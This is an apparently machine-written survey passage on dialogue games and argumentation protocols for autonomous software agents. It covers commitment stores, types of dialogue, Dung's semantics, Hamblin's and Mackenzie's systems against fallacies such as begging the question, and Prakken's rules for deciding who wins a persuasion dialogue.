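# Dialogue games and argumentation-based communication between autonomous agents

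## The parts of a dialogue game and the types of dialogue

A dialogue game is a conversation with explicit rules about what each participant may say at each point, what saying it commits them to, when the exchange ends and what counts as its outcome. Philosophers have studied such games since Aristotle, and in the twentieth century they used them to analyse fallacies and to give meaning to logical formulas. From the early 1990s, computer scientists adopted the idea to model legal reasoning, build tutoring programs and let software agents communicate. A software agent is a program that controls its own execution and pursues goals among other programs that do the same. In a dialogue game, agents can make claims, ask each other for reasons, give reasons and withdraw claims, as well as exchange data and offers.

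These games differ from the games of economics, which assign a payoff to each result. Many dialogue games have no winner. When there is one, winning might mean that the winner's claim is true, or only that the other side ran out of permitted replies.

### Why general agent languages were not enough

Before dialogue games, auctions were one of two main ways designers let agents deal with one another. Auctions are simple, and designers can often prove that the results have good properties. But the computer scientists McBurney and Parsons note in *Dialogue Games in Multi-Agent Systems* that bidders normally cannot give reasons for making a bid or turning one down. They think it reasonable to suppose that agents who can give reasons will reach agreement more often.

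The other way was a general-purpose language. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of work sponsored by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and the Agent Communications Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA ACL) was an attempt at an industry standard. Messages in both have two layers. The inner layer contains the topic, for example that it is raining today, in whatever logical language the agents share. The outer layer is a locution, a type of utterance such as *inform*. Agents can therefore use the same locutions for any subject.

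FIPA ACL is a general language, with 22 locutions, no rules about which may follow which, and no set order of speakers. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, argue that an agent using such a language has too many choices at each turn, which risks a "state-space explosion", where the number of possible conversations grows too fast for anyone to search or analyse. Even if two agents strictly alternate, five turns allow 22⁵ sequences of locutions, more than five million, without counting the choice of topic.

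Sincerity is also hard to verify in FIPA ACL. An agent may *inform* another of a proposition only if it believes the proposition, intends the hearer to believe it, and thinks the hearer has no view on it yet. To check this, an outsider would have to inspect the agent's internal state, which a sufficiently clever agent could fake. Critics also complained that the language did not support argument.

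To fix this problem, McBurney and Parsons proposed a protocol called Fatio, which adds five locutions (assert, question, challenge, justify and retract) to the existing 22, along with six rules for combining them. One rule obliges an agent to justify an assertion immediately after another agent questions or challenges it. The agent can then use only one of the 27 locutions, but it still chooses which justification to give. Rules like this keep a conversation manageable while leaving room for reasons. In 2009, McBurney and Parsons still listed as an open question when a dialogue game is preferable to an auction or a general language.

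### The parts of a game

McBurney and Parsons break a game down into kinds of rule, and Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives a similar breakdown that adds rules for the outcome. Combining the two gives seven parts:

1. Start rules fix the circumstances in which a dialogue begins.
2. Locutions are the types of utterance available. Most games have some way to assert a proposition, to question or contest it, and to justify it.
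3. Combination rules make a locution legal, illegal or obligatory depending on what has come before. A game might, for instance, forbid an agent to assert *p* and later not-*p* unless it retracts *p* in between.
4. Commitment rules determine what each utterance adds to or removes from a participant's commitment store, the public record of what that participant has taken on. They also deal with clashes, for example by letting a new assertion overwrite its opposite.
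5. Turn-taking rules fix who may speak next.
6. Termination rules fix when the dialogue ends.
7. Outcome rules fix what the result is. In a negotiation that is an allocation of resources, in a deliberation a decision, and in a persuasion dialogue a winner and a loser.

Prakken combines the rules about legal moves into a protocol. Leaving aside any background knowledge that the participants must respect, a protocol is a function *P* that takes the dialogue so far, *d*, and returns the set *P(d)* of legal next moves. Combination rules and turn-taking rules restrict *P(d)*, and the dialogue ends when *P(d)* is empty. A strategy is a player's own rule for choosing one move from *P(d)* and is not part of the game, so two agents can follow the same protocol and play very differently.

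Prakken's running example shows the commitment rules at work. Paul and Olga disagree about Paul's car. These are their first four moves, with the contents of each store after the move:

| Speaker | Utterance | Paul's store | Olga's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | claim *safe* | {*safe*} | empty |
| Olga | why *safe* | {*safe*} | empty |
| Paul | *safe* since *airbag* | {*safe*, *airbag*} | empty |
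| Olga | concede *airbag* | {*safe*, *airbag*} | {*airbag*} |

A claim adds its content to the speaker's store. A *why* adds nothing, so Olga can demand reasons without taking a position. A *since* adds at least the premises of the argument, and in some systems the conclusion too, which makes no difference here because Paul has already claimed it. A concession adds what the speaker concedes, so Olga now has *airbag* in her store but not *safe*, and she can still say that an airbag does not make a car safe. In the longer version she says this, and later adds that the car's top speed is very high. Paul then retracts *safe*, which removes it from his store but leaves *airbag* there.

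In Prakken's specification, the change to a commitment store depends only on the latest move and on what the stores held just before it. Anyone with a transcript can therefore work out what each store contained at any point, without access to either agent's internal state.

### Commitment is not belief

The store records what Paul has said he stands by, which may not be what he thinks. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose 1970 book *Fallacies* is the usual starting point for modern work on commitment stores, described a speaker's store as a kind of persona of beliefs that "need not correspond with his real beliefs", in a passage quoted by McBurney and Parsons. Prakken gives the example of an accused person who publicly maintains their innocence while knowing they are guilty. In Prakken's specification, each agent has a store and may also have a separate belief base, which holds the private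 and possibly inconsistent information the agent reasons from. The specification assumes no relation between the two.

A designer can add a relation between what an agent knows and what it may assert. McBurney and Parsons (2000), in *A formal framework for inter-agent dialogues*, mention a common rule that an agent may assert a statement only if it can already build an argument or proof for it from its own knowledge. This rule is weaker than the sincerity condition on *inform*, since an agent with inconsistent information may well be able to argue for something it does not believe. McBurney and Parsons also point out that commitment to *p* may mean no more than having an argument for *p*.

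Commitments can also bind a speaker outside the dialogue. For example, an offer in a commercial negotiation can commit the speaker to a later sale on those terms. The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe treat every commitment as an obligation to some course of action, with the duty to defend a claim as a special case. McBurney and Parsons tend toward the same view for software agents, because agents usually enter a dialogue to achieve something outside it.

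An agent's commitments can differ from its beliefs, which limits what we can conclude from the result of a dialogue. When Paul retracts a claim, we know only that he no longer defends it. We need a further assumption about Paul to conclude that he has changed his mind, and a different assumption to conclude that the car is unsafe.

### Six types of dialogue

The rules that make sense for a dialogue depend on its purpose. For example, a persuasion dialogue must allow retraction, because the point is that someone may give up a position, while an inquiry in the strict sense mostly forbids it, because it is supposed to build only on what the participants have firmly established. Most designers of agent dialogues start from Walton and Krabbe's 1995 classification, which separates conversations by their starting situation, the participants' shared goal and their individual goals. Walton and Macagno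 (2007) reproduce it in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, and its core is as follows.

| Type | Starting situation | Shared goal | Individual goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | Persuade the other side |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | More knowledge, and agreement | Find a proof, or destroy one |
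| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best out of it for oneself |
| Deliberation | A need for action | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome |
| Information-seeking | One party's ignorance | Spread knowledge and reveal positions | Gain, pass on, show or hide personal knowledge |
| Eristic | Conflict and antagonism | A provisional accommodation in the relationship | Strike the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers |

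Persuasion and negotiation both start from a conflict, and people easily confuse them. Persuasion concerns opinions, and a party to it commits to the truth of a proposition. Negotiation concerns interests, and a party commits to conceding goods or services in the hope of getting a comparable concession back. For example, a seller who lowers the price has not admitted that the goods were worth less.

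Inquiry and deliberation start from an open problem. Participants in an inquiry try to establish whether something is true, and participants in a deliberation try to decide what to do. A deliberation can end without general agreement if someone with the authority to decide does so. Information-seeking starts with one party lacking information that the other has, or ought to have. Eristic dialogue is a quarrel that substitutes for a physical fight, and it has so few rules that designers of agents have mostly not used it.

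Persuasion is the type of dialogue most relevant to the question of what winning shows. Prakken points out that a persuasion dialogue between two people is zero-sum, because one side's win is the other's loss. He suggests that this may be the main difference between persuasion and information-seeking, deliberation and inquiry.

In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton calls the dialogue types normative models, which need not match any real exchange exactly. Real conversations mix the types. Walton and Krabbe never said that their list was complete, and Walton's later version has a seventh type, discovery.

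McBurney and Parsons have a more basic objection to the third column of the table. In 2000 they described the shared goals as goals of the dialogue itself, but by 2009 they argued that only participants can have goals, because only participants are sentient. Participants in a negotiation may seem to want a deal, but one may have joined to delay a deal or to prove that none is possible. Another may want to collect information about the other parties or send a signal to somebody outside the negotiation. Participants may also hide their goals. On this view, it makes sense to speak only of participants' goals and dialogue outcomes.

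The objection doesn't need to appeal to sentience, which is an odd reason to give in a chapter about software. It is enough that participants, not dialogues, choose the moves. The third column is still useful. Prakken, following the linguist Lauri Carlson, judges whether an utterance is appropriate by whether it furthers the goal of the dialogue, and a designer can apply that test without supposing that any participant has that goal. The column then lists the purposes for which people write the rules. It doesn't show that agents in a negotiation want a deal, and a designer who assumes they do will build a protocol that works only for cooperative players.

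### Which arguments survive attack

The rules so far regulate who may say what, but they don't determine which arguments should prevail. Most work on agent dialogue uses the answer given in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which sets out to make precise the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best".

Dung's starting point is the argumentation framework, a set of arguments together with a relation that records which argument attacks which. One can draw it as dots and arrows. Everything else about the arguments, including their content and who made them, drops out. An argumentation semantics is then a rule that picks out, from the arrows alone, the sets of arguments that a reasoner could accept together. Each such set is an extension. The definitions build up in three steps:

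- A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another, or itself.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, something in the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all of its own members.

The grounded and preferred semantics matter most for dialogue games. *F(S)* denotes the set of all arguments that a set *S* defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which *F(S) = S*. In a finite framework, one finds it by starting with the empty set and applying *F* until nothing changes. The first round adds the arguments that nothing attacks, the next adds those that the first ones defend, and so on. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. Every framework has at least one preferred extension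 and may have several. A sceptical reasoner accepts only the arguments that appear in all of them, and a credulous reasoner accepts any argument that appears in at least one. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, describe the grounded extension as the least questionable position one can take, and preferred semantics as an attempt to accept as many arguments as one reasonably can.

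A chain of three arguments shows the machinery running. The example comes from Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*:

- A: Mary does not limit her phone usage, so she has a large phone bill.
- B: Mary has a speech disorder, so she limits her phone usage.
- C: Mary is a singer, so she does not have a speech disorder.

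B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so *F*(∅) = {C}. The set {C} defends A, because C attacks A's only attacker, so *F*({C}) = {A, C}. Applying *F* again changes nothing, so {A, C} is the grounded extension. It is also the only preferred extension, because nothing defends B against C. This chain is a simple case of reinstatement, in which an attacked argument is accepted because its attacker is rejected.

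The floating form has a fourth argument. Rahwan and colleagues illustrate it with an animal named Cody:

- A: Cody does not fly, so Cody cannot escape by flying.
- B: Cody is a bird, so Cody flies.
- C: Cody is a rabbit, so Cody is not a bird.
- D: Cody is a cat, so Cody is not a bird.

B attacks A as before. C and D both attack B, and they also attack each other, since nothing is both a rabbit and a cat. Every argument now has an attacker, so *F*(∅) is empty, and so is the grounded extension. The preferred extensions are {A, C} and {A, D}. In each, C or D defends A by attacking B, and also attacks the other. A sceptical reasoner under preferred semantics therefore accepts A and suspends judgement on whether Cody is a rabbit or a cat, while a reasoner under grounded semantics accepts nothing.

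There is a case for accepting A and a case for withholding acceptance. B is wrong whichever of C and D is right, so it seems perverse not to accept A. But A's recovery then rests on two arguments, each of which stands only if we assume it defeats the other. The formalism does not settle which consideration should prevail, so a protocol designer has to choose a semantics, and that choice can decide who wins.

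Both calculations also assume that the whole set of arguments is given, but participants in a dialogue present arguments one at a time and may withhold some. If nobody mentions in the first example that Mary is a singer, the framework contains only A and B, and the grounded extension is {B}, which excludes A. The second example without D is the simple chain, and A belongs to its grounded extension. If a participant tries to help A by adding D, a second attack on B, A is no longer in the extension.

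## Hamblin's and Mackenzie's dialogue systems and the study of fallacies

The commitment store came out of an attempt to repair the theory of fallacies. In *Fallacies*, Hamblin complained that logic textbooks passed on a list of bad arguments with stock examples, many of them from Aristotle. "We have no theory of fallacy at all," he wrote, in the sense in which logicians have theories of correct inference. In *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, the philosopher Jim Mackenzie (2011) quotes this remark and Walton's recollection that good students used to tell young lecturers that the textbook examples were not convincing.

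Begging the question shows why ordinary logic is little help in studying fallacies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately: unlimited freedom of speech must benefit the state, because it is in the community's interest that everyone be perfectly free to express their sentiments. The premise and the conclusion are the same proposition in different words, so the premise cannot be true and the conclusion false, which makes the argument valid. The problem has to do with offering it to somebody who doubts the conclusion.

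Hamblin proposed to study fallacies by writing rules for a conversation. The rules determine which of the possible dialogues between two players are legal, and a theorist can then check whether a fallacious exchange breaks them. He required the rules to be precise but not realistic, and he hoped they would help explain real arguments. According to Mackenzie, who joined Hamblin's seminar in 1968, fallacies were mainly an illustration, and Hamblin's larger aim was to understand logic itself as something that happens between at least two people.

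### Hamblin's why-because system

Hamblin's best-known example is the Why-Because System with Questions, which Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, restate in full. White and Black take turns, normally with one locution each. They have five locutions:

| Locution | What the other player must reply | Effect on the stores |
|---|---|---|
| Statement *S* | No fixed reply | Adds *S* to the speaker's store, and to the hearer's unless the hearer at once denies, disclaims or challenges it |
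| No commitment *S* | No fixed reply | Removes *S* from the speaker's store, unless *S* is an axiom |
| Question *S*, *T*? | State one of them, deny them all, or declare no commitment | Adds "*S* or *T*" to the speaker's store, and to the hearer's unless the hearer rejects or disclaims it |
| Why *S*? | Deny *S*, declare no commitment to it, give a definitional equivalent, or state *T* and "if *T* then *S*" | Adds *S* to the hearer's store, unless the hearer denies or disclaims it |
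| Resolve *S* | Withdraw *S* or withdraw not-*S* | None until the reply |

Silence therefore counts as consent. If White asks whether Bob took the rake on Monday or Tuesday and Black does not object at once, both players are committed to the claim that Bob took it on one of those days. Loaded questions work on people in roughly the same way.

Hamblin let the commitment stores contain contradictions. To keep a store consistent, a player would have to notice even remote consequences of what it contains, and few real arguers can do that. One player can instead use *resolve* to make the other give up one half of a contradiction.

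The system also has no burden of proof in the usual sense. Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, notes that Hamblin replaced it with the simpler idea of "initiative", roughly having the upper hand at a given point. Walton's example is a dispute over whether Bob stole Kathy's rake. Alfred says that Mary saw Bob take it, and Dana replies that Mary has lied in the past. Alfred ignores this and asks Dana to prove that Bob did not steal it. Hamblin's basic rules allow this because they don't require any particular reply to a statement.

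They allow circles as well. White asks why *A*, and Black answers *B* and "if *B* then *A*". White asks why *B*, and Black answers *A* and "if *A* then *B*". Hamblin considered two optional rules that would stop this:

- A player may ask *why S* only if *S* is in the hearer's store and not in the player's own.
- The reasons given in reply must already be in both stores.

Under the second rule, Black can offer *B* only if White already accepts it. But then the first rule prevents White from asking why *B*, so the circular argument never gets to its second step. Walton reports that Hamblin thought the second rule unnecessarily strong. A player who follows it can't answer a challenge with any fact the other side hasn't yet accepted.

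Even so, Woods and Walton found a dialogue that neither rule blocks. At the start, both players accept *B* and both conditionals, and Black also accepts *A*.

1. White asks why *A*. Black answers *B* and "if *B* then *A*".
2. White accepts *A*. Black changes the subject.
3. White has second thoughts, withdraws *B* and asks why *B*. Black answers *A* and "if *A* then *B*".
4. White accepts *B* again.

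Each step is legal because *A* is in both stores by step 3. Yet White seems to have accepted *A* on the basis of *B*, and then *B* on the basis of *A*.

Woods and Walton then questioned their own example. White was free to retract *B* and to change course again, so White may only be vacillating. The rules also don't record why White accepted *A*, and White may have found other grounds for it in the meantime. They traced the difficulty to retraction. In a cumulative system, where whatever a player has accepted stays accepted, a circle is easy to define because the conclusion has to be new at the point where the premises are already established. Once players can retract, that order is no longer fixed, and Woods and Walton saw no effective way to prohibit every dialogue that would look circular from the cumulative point of view.

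### Mackenzie's DC

Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, took up the case they had found hard. His system, DC, again has two players under the same rules and five locutions: claim, withdrawal, question, challenge and resolution demand. The rules below follow a version that David Moore amended for a tutoring program, as Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003), in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, set it out. Five of them govern the stores:

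- Both stores start empty.
- A claim of *p* adds *p* to both stores.
- A withdrawal of *p* removes *p* from the speaker's store.
- A claim of *q* in answer to *why p* adds both *q* and "if *q* then *p*" to both stores.
- A challenge, *why p*, removes *p* from the challenger's store and makes sure it is in the other player's. It also adds *why p* itself to the challenger's store.

Six more govern the moves:

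- Players alternate, with one locution each.
- Neither may state what is already in both stores.
- The answer to the question whether *p* must be *p*, not-*p* or no commitment.
- The answer to *why p* must be a withdrawal of *p*, a claim that the challenger does not have under challenge, or a demand for resolution if the challenger's own commitments immediately imply *p*.
- A player may demand resolution only if the other is committed to an immediate inconsistency, or has just withdrawn or challenged an immediate consequence of their own commitments.
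- The answer to such a demand must be to withdraw one of the offending statements or affirm the disputed consequence.

With these rules, a simple circular dialogue runs as follows.

| Move | White's store afterwards | Black's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. White: claim *p* | *p* | *p* |
| 2. Black: why *p* | *p* | *why p* |
| 3. White: claim *q* | *p*, *q*, if *q* then *p* | *why p*, *q*, if *q* then *p* |
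| 4. Black: why *q* | *p*, *q*, if *q* then *p* | *why p*, *why q*, if *q* then *p* |
| 5. White: claim *p* | Illegal | Illegal |

The rule about answering challenges blocks move 5 because *why p* is still in Black's store. The ban on repetition would not have blocked it, since *p* is no longer in the store. White must now withdraw *q* or find a reason that Black has not challenged. Move 3 shows an advantage over Hamblin's optional rules, because White could offer *q* even though Black had never accepted it.

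The word "immediately" limits what the rules about resolution demand of players. Prakken gives the example that *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*" immediately imply *q*, but not *r*, because *r* takes a second step. Moore and Hobbes (1996), in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, explain that Mackenzie wanted to compile the list of immediate inferences by observing which conditionals people find it "bizarre" to deny.

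Protecting a list of inferences makes it hard to argue about whether they are valid. In DL3, a descendant of DC, no player may withdraw or challenge a conditional that expresses an immediate consequence. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) describes the effect on a dispute about disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "*P* or *Q*" and "not *P*" to *Q*, which some logicians reject. A player who rejects it cannot say so until someone has shown that it isn't a principle of logic, which is the very point in dispute. Mackenzie and the logician Graham Priest suggested using whatever principles people accept in practice. But a classical logician may well refuse to settle logic by observing people, and the players would then disagree about whether practice should decide what counts as logic.

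### Forbidding a circle and explaining the fallacy

DC forbids the circle in the table, but it may not capture what is wrong with begging the question. According to Yuan and colleagues, Woods and Walton objected in 1982 that DC also bans sequences that are not question-begging. The problem comes from the recorded challenge. Even if Black asks why *p*, gets a good answer and raises no further objection, *why p* stays in the store, so White can't use *p* to support anything else.

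Mackenzie later changed the rule to require that a reason be "acceptable" to the challenger, meaning that the challenger did not have it under challenge or that it followed from the challenger's commitments by one step of modus ponens. The new rule lets White use a claim after defending it, but still stops the circle in the table because Black's challenge to *q* removed one of the two premises from which *p* follows.

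Yuan and colleagues tested DC by having two programs, Simon and Chris, debate capital punishment. The programs chose at random from the moves their strategies proposed, and a referee program enforced the amended rules, which did not include Mackenzie's later change. In four transcripts with 258 legal moves, the researchers judged 19 moves fallacious and 24 of the referee's 35 interventions wrong. One of the wrong interventions stopped Chris from using the claim that innocent people get killed, which Chris had earlier defended without objection from Simon.

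Mackenzie's change would have fixed that case, but the researchers found another that it would not. Simon asked why truth is always on the side of most people, and Chris answered that capital punishment is not acceptable. This was Chris's own thesis in the debate, but Simon had never formally challenged it, so it counted as an acceptable answer.

The counts deserve little weight because the researchers did the judging themselves and random players produce exchanges that no person would. But random play is good at finding flaws in a set of rules, and one clear counterexample is enough to show that a flaw exists.

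The transcripts also exposed a problem with committing both players to every claim. Simon said that capital punishment is acceptable, and Chris said that it is not. Simon then demanded that Chris resolve the contradiction in Chris's commitment store. DC's rules had put Simon's claim in that store, so they produced a straw man: the demand attacked a position that Chris did not hold. Hamblin's original system would have avoided this, because an immediate denial keeps a statement out of the hearer's store.

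Yuan and colleagues responded with a revised system, DE. It records what a player has asserted separately from what the player has merely let pass, and allows challenges only to assertions. A reason is acceptable if the challenger is committed to it, if it follows immediately from the challenger's commitments, or if it has never been in the challenger's store. In three transcripts with 146 legal moves, the researchers found no question-begging, and they agreed with the referee all three times it was banned. The straw man remained in a different form, since a player who said nothing after the other's denial could face a demand to resolve a contradiction that the denial had created.

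These rules seem to detect begging the question by its usual traces in a transcript, not define it. Woods and Walton suggest defining it in terms of knowledge, so that an argument is circular for a listener who would have to know the conclusion to know a premise. DC's rule depends only on who has challenged what. An outsider can therefore apply it easily, but it errs in both directions because a listener's doubts can differ from the list of challenges. The rule also doesn't explain why a challenged claim makes a bad reason. The natural explanation is that such a claim gives the doubter no new ground for belief, which is a point about knowledge. Šuster (2020), in *Begging the Question*, defends a hybrid view in which begging the question is a wrong move in a dialogue, but the reason for the rule against it is epistemic.

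### Walton and Krabbe's persuasion games

Mackenzie also gave DC no defined end or outcome, so nobody can win. Most moves do not have to relate to earlier ones. Prakken points out that this exchange is legal: White claims *p*, Black claims *q*, White asks whether *r*, Black claims not-*r*, and White retracts *s*. The advantage of rules without a goal is that designers can adapt them. McBurney and Parsons describe an agent protocol from 2000 that builds on DC but keeps only asserting, accepting, questioning and challenging, with no way to withdraw. Yuan and colleagues had to add a rule to give the capital-punishment debates a loser. Under it, a player loses once their thesis has left their store and the opponent's thesis has entered it for good.

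Walton and Krabbe's (1995) permissive persuasion dialogue (PPD) is much stricter about relevance. Before play starts, each player may declare assertions and concessions. From then on, players must use each turn to respond to every challenge and argument in the opponent's previous turn. A player who receives an argument must concede or challenge each premise, including the unstated one that links the premises to the conclusion. The game ends after a fixed number of turns. A player wins by getting the opponent either to concede the player's assertion or to retract their own.

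An assertion is a claim that a player puts forward, as an initial thesis or as a premise, and must defend if challenged. A concession is a claim that a player grants the opponent and does not have to defend. Concessions can still be used against the player who made them, as an example of Prakken's shows. White has asserted *a*. Black conceded *f* before the game and has used *j* as a premise in an argument. White now argues for *a* from *f* and *j*, and Black concedes that *f* and *j* together imply *a*. Black's commitments now imply White's thesis, so Black must either concede *a* or retract something. Black retracts *f*, and if the game stops there, neither side has won.

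White's argument went almost as well as it could have, but White didn't win, because Black could retract a concession without further penalty. A win in PPD shows that the loser gave in on the disputed assertion, when another option may have been open, but not that the premises were true.

Walton and Krabbe's rigorous game, RPD, is about what follows from the players' commitments. Prakken compares it to the dialogue logic of the philosopher Paul Lorenzen, in which one player defends a formula and the other attacks it. The formula is valid if the defender has a strategy that wins against every attack. If the defender in such a game can always win, the thesis follows from what the opponent has granted, though those concessions may be false. A single win shows less, since the opponent may have played badly.

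Walton and Krabbe also recognised a third kind of commitment, which they called dark-side commitments. These are hidden commitments that players bring to the dialogue, often unknowingly, and that stay fixed throughout. The idea fits human argument well, because people often discover under questioning that they have been relying on something they never stated. It is less suited to software because, although a designer can give an agent a private belief base, it is hard to model a commitment that the agent itself does not know about. Prakken leaves dark-side commitments out when he works through the game. With them, PPD also loses one of the main attractions of commitment stores, because an observer with only the transcript cannot always tell which moves are legal.

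Prakken finds other limits of PPD when he tries to fit Paul and Olga's argument about the car into it. When Olga grants that the car has an airbag, she must also concede or challenge the unstated premise that a car with an airbag is safe. If she concedes it, her commitments imply that the car is safe, so she has to concede that too. If she challenges it, Paul has to argue for it, which he never does in the original conversation. Later, Olga cites newspaper reports of airbags going off without cause, and Paul wants to reply that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. PPD does not allow counterarguments, so he can only ask why the reports would make the car unsafe. Later persuasion protocols allow his reply by recording which earlier move each new move answers and letting one argument attack another.

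## Persuasion protocols and how a winner is decided

Paul could not give his reply about newspapers in Walton and Krabbe's game because the game uses a monotonic logic, which means a new premise never cancels a conclusion that already follows. Most protocols for legal reasoning and for software agents use a nonmonotonic logic instead. Olga can then accept that the car has an airbag and that cars with airbags are usually safe, and still argue that this car is not safe.

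Prakken's specification covers both kinds of system. It separates the topic language, in which the players talk about the car, from the communication language, which supplies the locutions. A logic for the topic language determines which reasons support which conclusions. A dialogue may also have a context, a fixed and consistent body of knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the statutes in a lawsuit or the description of a machine in a dialogue about why it broke down. Paul and Olga's dialogue has no context, so everything they rely on is open to challenge.

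The specification puts few conditions on the rules for deciding who wins and loses. No participant can both win and lose, and nobody can win unless somebody loses. A winner also cannot have changed sides, so a winning proponent must still be committed to the topic and a winning opponent must not be.

### The whole argument about the car

In the first four moves, Paul claimed that his car is safe, Olga asked why, Paul cited the airbag, and Olga conceded that it has one. The argument then continues:

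| Move | Utterance | Change to the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Olga | claim not-*safe* | adds not-*safe* |
| 6. Paul | why not-*safe* | none |
| 7. Olga | not-*safe* since *newspaper* | adds *newspaper* |
| 8. Paul | concede *newspaper* | adds *newspaper* |
| 9. Paul | *so what* since *unreliable* | adds *unreliable* |
| 10. Olga | not-*safe* since *fast* | adds *fast* |
| 11. Paul | retract *safe* | removes *safe* |

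Here *newspaper* stands for the reports of airbags going off without cause, *unreliable* for the claim that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters, and *fast* for the car's high top speed. At the end, Paul's store contains at least *airbag*, *newspaper* and *unreliable*. Olga's contains at least not-*safe*, *airbag*, *newspaper* and *fast*. Some systems would add more because they also commit a speaker to the link between premises and conclusion.

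The players attack arguments in two ways. Olga's moves 7 and 10 are rebuttals, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. Paul's move 9 is an undercutter. He grants that the newspapers printed the reports but denies that the reports support Olga's conclusion. Olga never answers this. She returns to Paul's original argument and attacks it in a different way, and if that attack succeeds, she will not need to defend the newspapers.

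### Turns and replies

A multiple-move protocol lets Olga concede that the car has an airbag and then claim, in the same turn, that the car is not safe. Under a unique-move protocol, the turn passes after every move, so she would have to choose one. Mackenzie's DC is a unique-move protocol, and Prakken's version of the dialogue in DC leaves out the concessions.

A protocol can also limit how often players may answer the same move. In a unique-reply protocol, Olga could attack the airbag argument only once, so if her attack based on the newspaper reports failed, she could not try another. This keeps dialogues short and penalises a player who starts with a weak argument. But it can be unfair. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) gives a case in which the opponent's best attack uses premises from two of the proponent's arguments. By the time the proponent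 has stated both, the opponent has used her one reply and cannot make the attack, which a multiple-reply protocol would allow.

In an immediate-response protocol, the turn passes as soon as the speaker takes the lead, so the protocol needs a rule for deciding who is ahead while the dialogue is still in progress. Olga could not give both of her arguments in one turn under such a protocol, because the first would already put her ahead. This is a drawback in settings like a parliamentary debate, where speakers cannot answer each other immediately and must respond to everything in the previous speech.

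Even under immediate response, players may leave the latest move unanswered. Olga can postpone her answer about the newspapers, perhaps forever, which Walton and Krabbe's PPD would not allow. Strict rules make most sense when time and resources are short.

### Winning by concession and winning by verdict

In pure persuasion, the winner depends on the players' commitment stores. With two players, the proponent wins as soon as the opponent concedes the topic, and the opponent wins as soon as the proponent retracts it. Olga therefore wins at move 11. Although she argued that the car is unsafe, Paul's store does not contain not-*safe*, so nobody would have won if the topic had been that the car is unsafe.

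In pure persuasion, the players fully control the result. Olga could not have won as long as Paul kept claiming that his car is safe, and he could have done so indefinitely. The same is true of PPD and of DiaLaw, a game that Lodder designed for legal disputes. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) also let concession or retraction decide debates between people and language models, and recorded a draw when a debate reached its time or turn limit.

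The alternative is conflict resolution, in which a player can lose without conceding. For example, a court can convict a defendant who still maintains their innocence.

In some protocols, the winner depends on whether the statements the parties have accepted logically support the main claim. Gordon's Pleadings Game, from 1994, models the stage of a civil case where the parties work out what the court must settle. Each claim or premise that one side concedes becomes part of a shared background theory. If no disputed issues remain at the end, the plaintiff wins when the theory supports the main claim, and the defendant wins otherwise. If issues remain, there is no winner and the case goes to trial.

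In other systems, a third party decides the winner. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) adds a judge to the two-player game. While the two sides argue, the judge rules on which moves are admissible and on who must support a disputed statement. Afterwards, only the judge may speak, and the judge decides the case by giving arguments, for instance that one piece of evidence outweighs another.

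In the article's main example, a plaintiff demands 500 euros under a contract. The defendant pleads insanity at the time of the agreement, and the plaintiff replies that nobody could have known, because the defendant looked normal throughout. The judge rejects this reply because the plaintiff could have checked the court's register, and denies the claim. Neither side had mentioned the register, but judges can introduce arguments of their own, and the verdict then depends on the quality of those arguments. If the defendant concedes the main claim or the plaintiff retracts it, however, the judge has to end the case with that result.

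### Attacks, surrenders and the current winner

A protocol without a judge can still penalise stubbornness by keeping score throughout the dialogue, as Prakken's 2005 framework does. He expects few real dialogues to end in a concession, because players can always look for new information or challenge the premises of the latest argument. He expects most to end because the participants agree to stop, and a rule that works at any time can still be used to determine the winner.

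In the framework, a proponent defends one topic against one opponent. Every move after the first replies to one earlier move by the other player, not necessarily the latest. The reply is either an attack, which continues that line of dispute, or a surrender, which ends it.

| Move | Attacks on it | Surrenders to it |
|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | why *p* | concede *p* |
| why *p* | *p* since *S* | retract *p* |
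| *p* since *S* | why *q*, where *q* is a premise in *S*; or a counterargument that defeats it | concede a premise or the conclusion |
| concede *p* | none | none |
| retract *p* | none | none |

Prakken's more general reply table also has a *question* locution and lets a player answer a claim with the opposite claim, as Olga did at move 5. Without the option of making an opposite claim, Olga has to give her newspaper argument directly, which shortens the dialogue by two moves.

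The most permissive protocol in the framework lets either player speak at any time once the proponent has opened and the opponent has replied. Players must keep to the table and follow five other rules:

- The dialogue opens with a claim or an argument.
- Players may not reply to their own moves.
- A player who replies to the same move again must say something different.
- A player who has surrendered on a point may not go back and attack it.
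- A player who concedes a claim must do so at the place where the other player introduced it.

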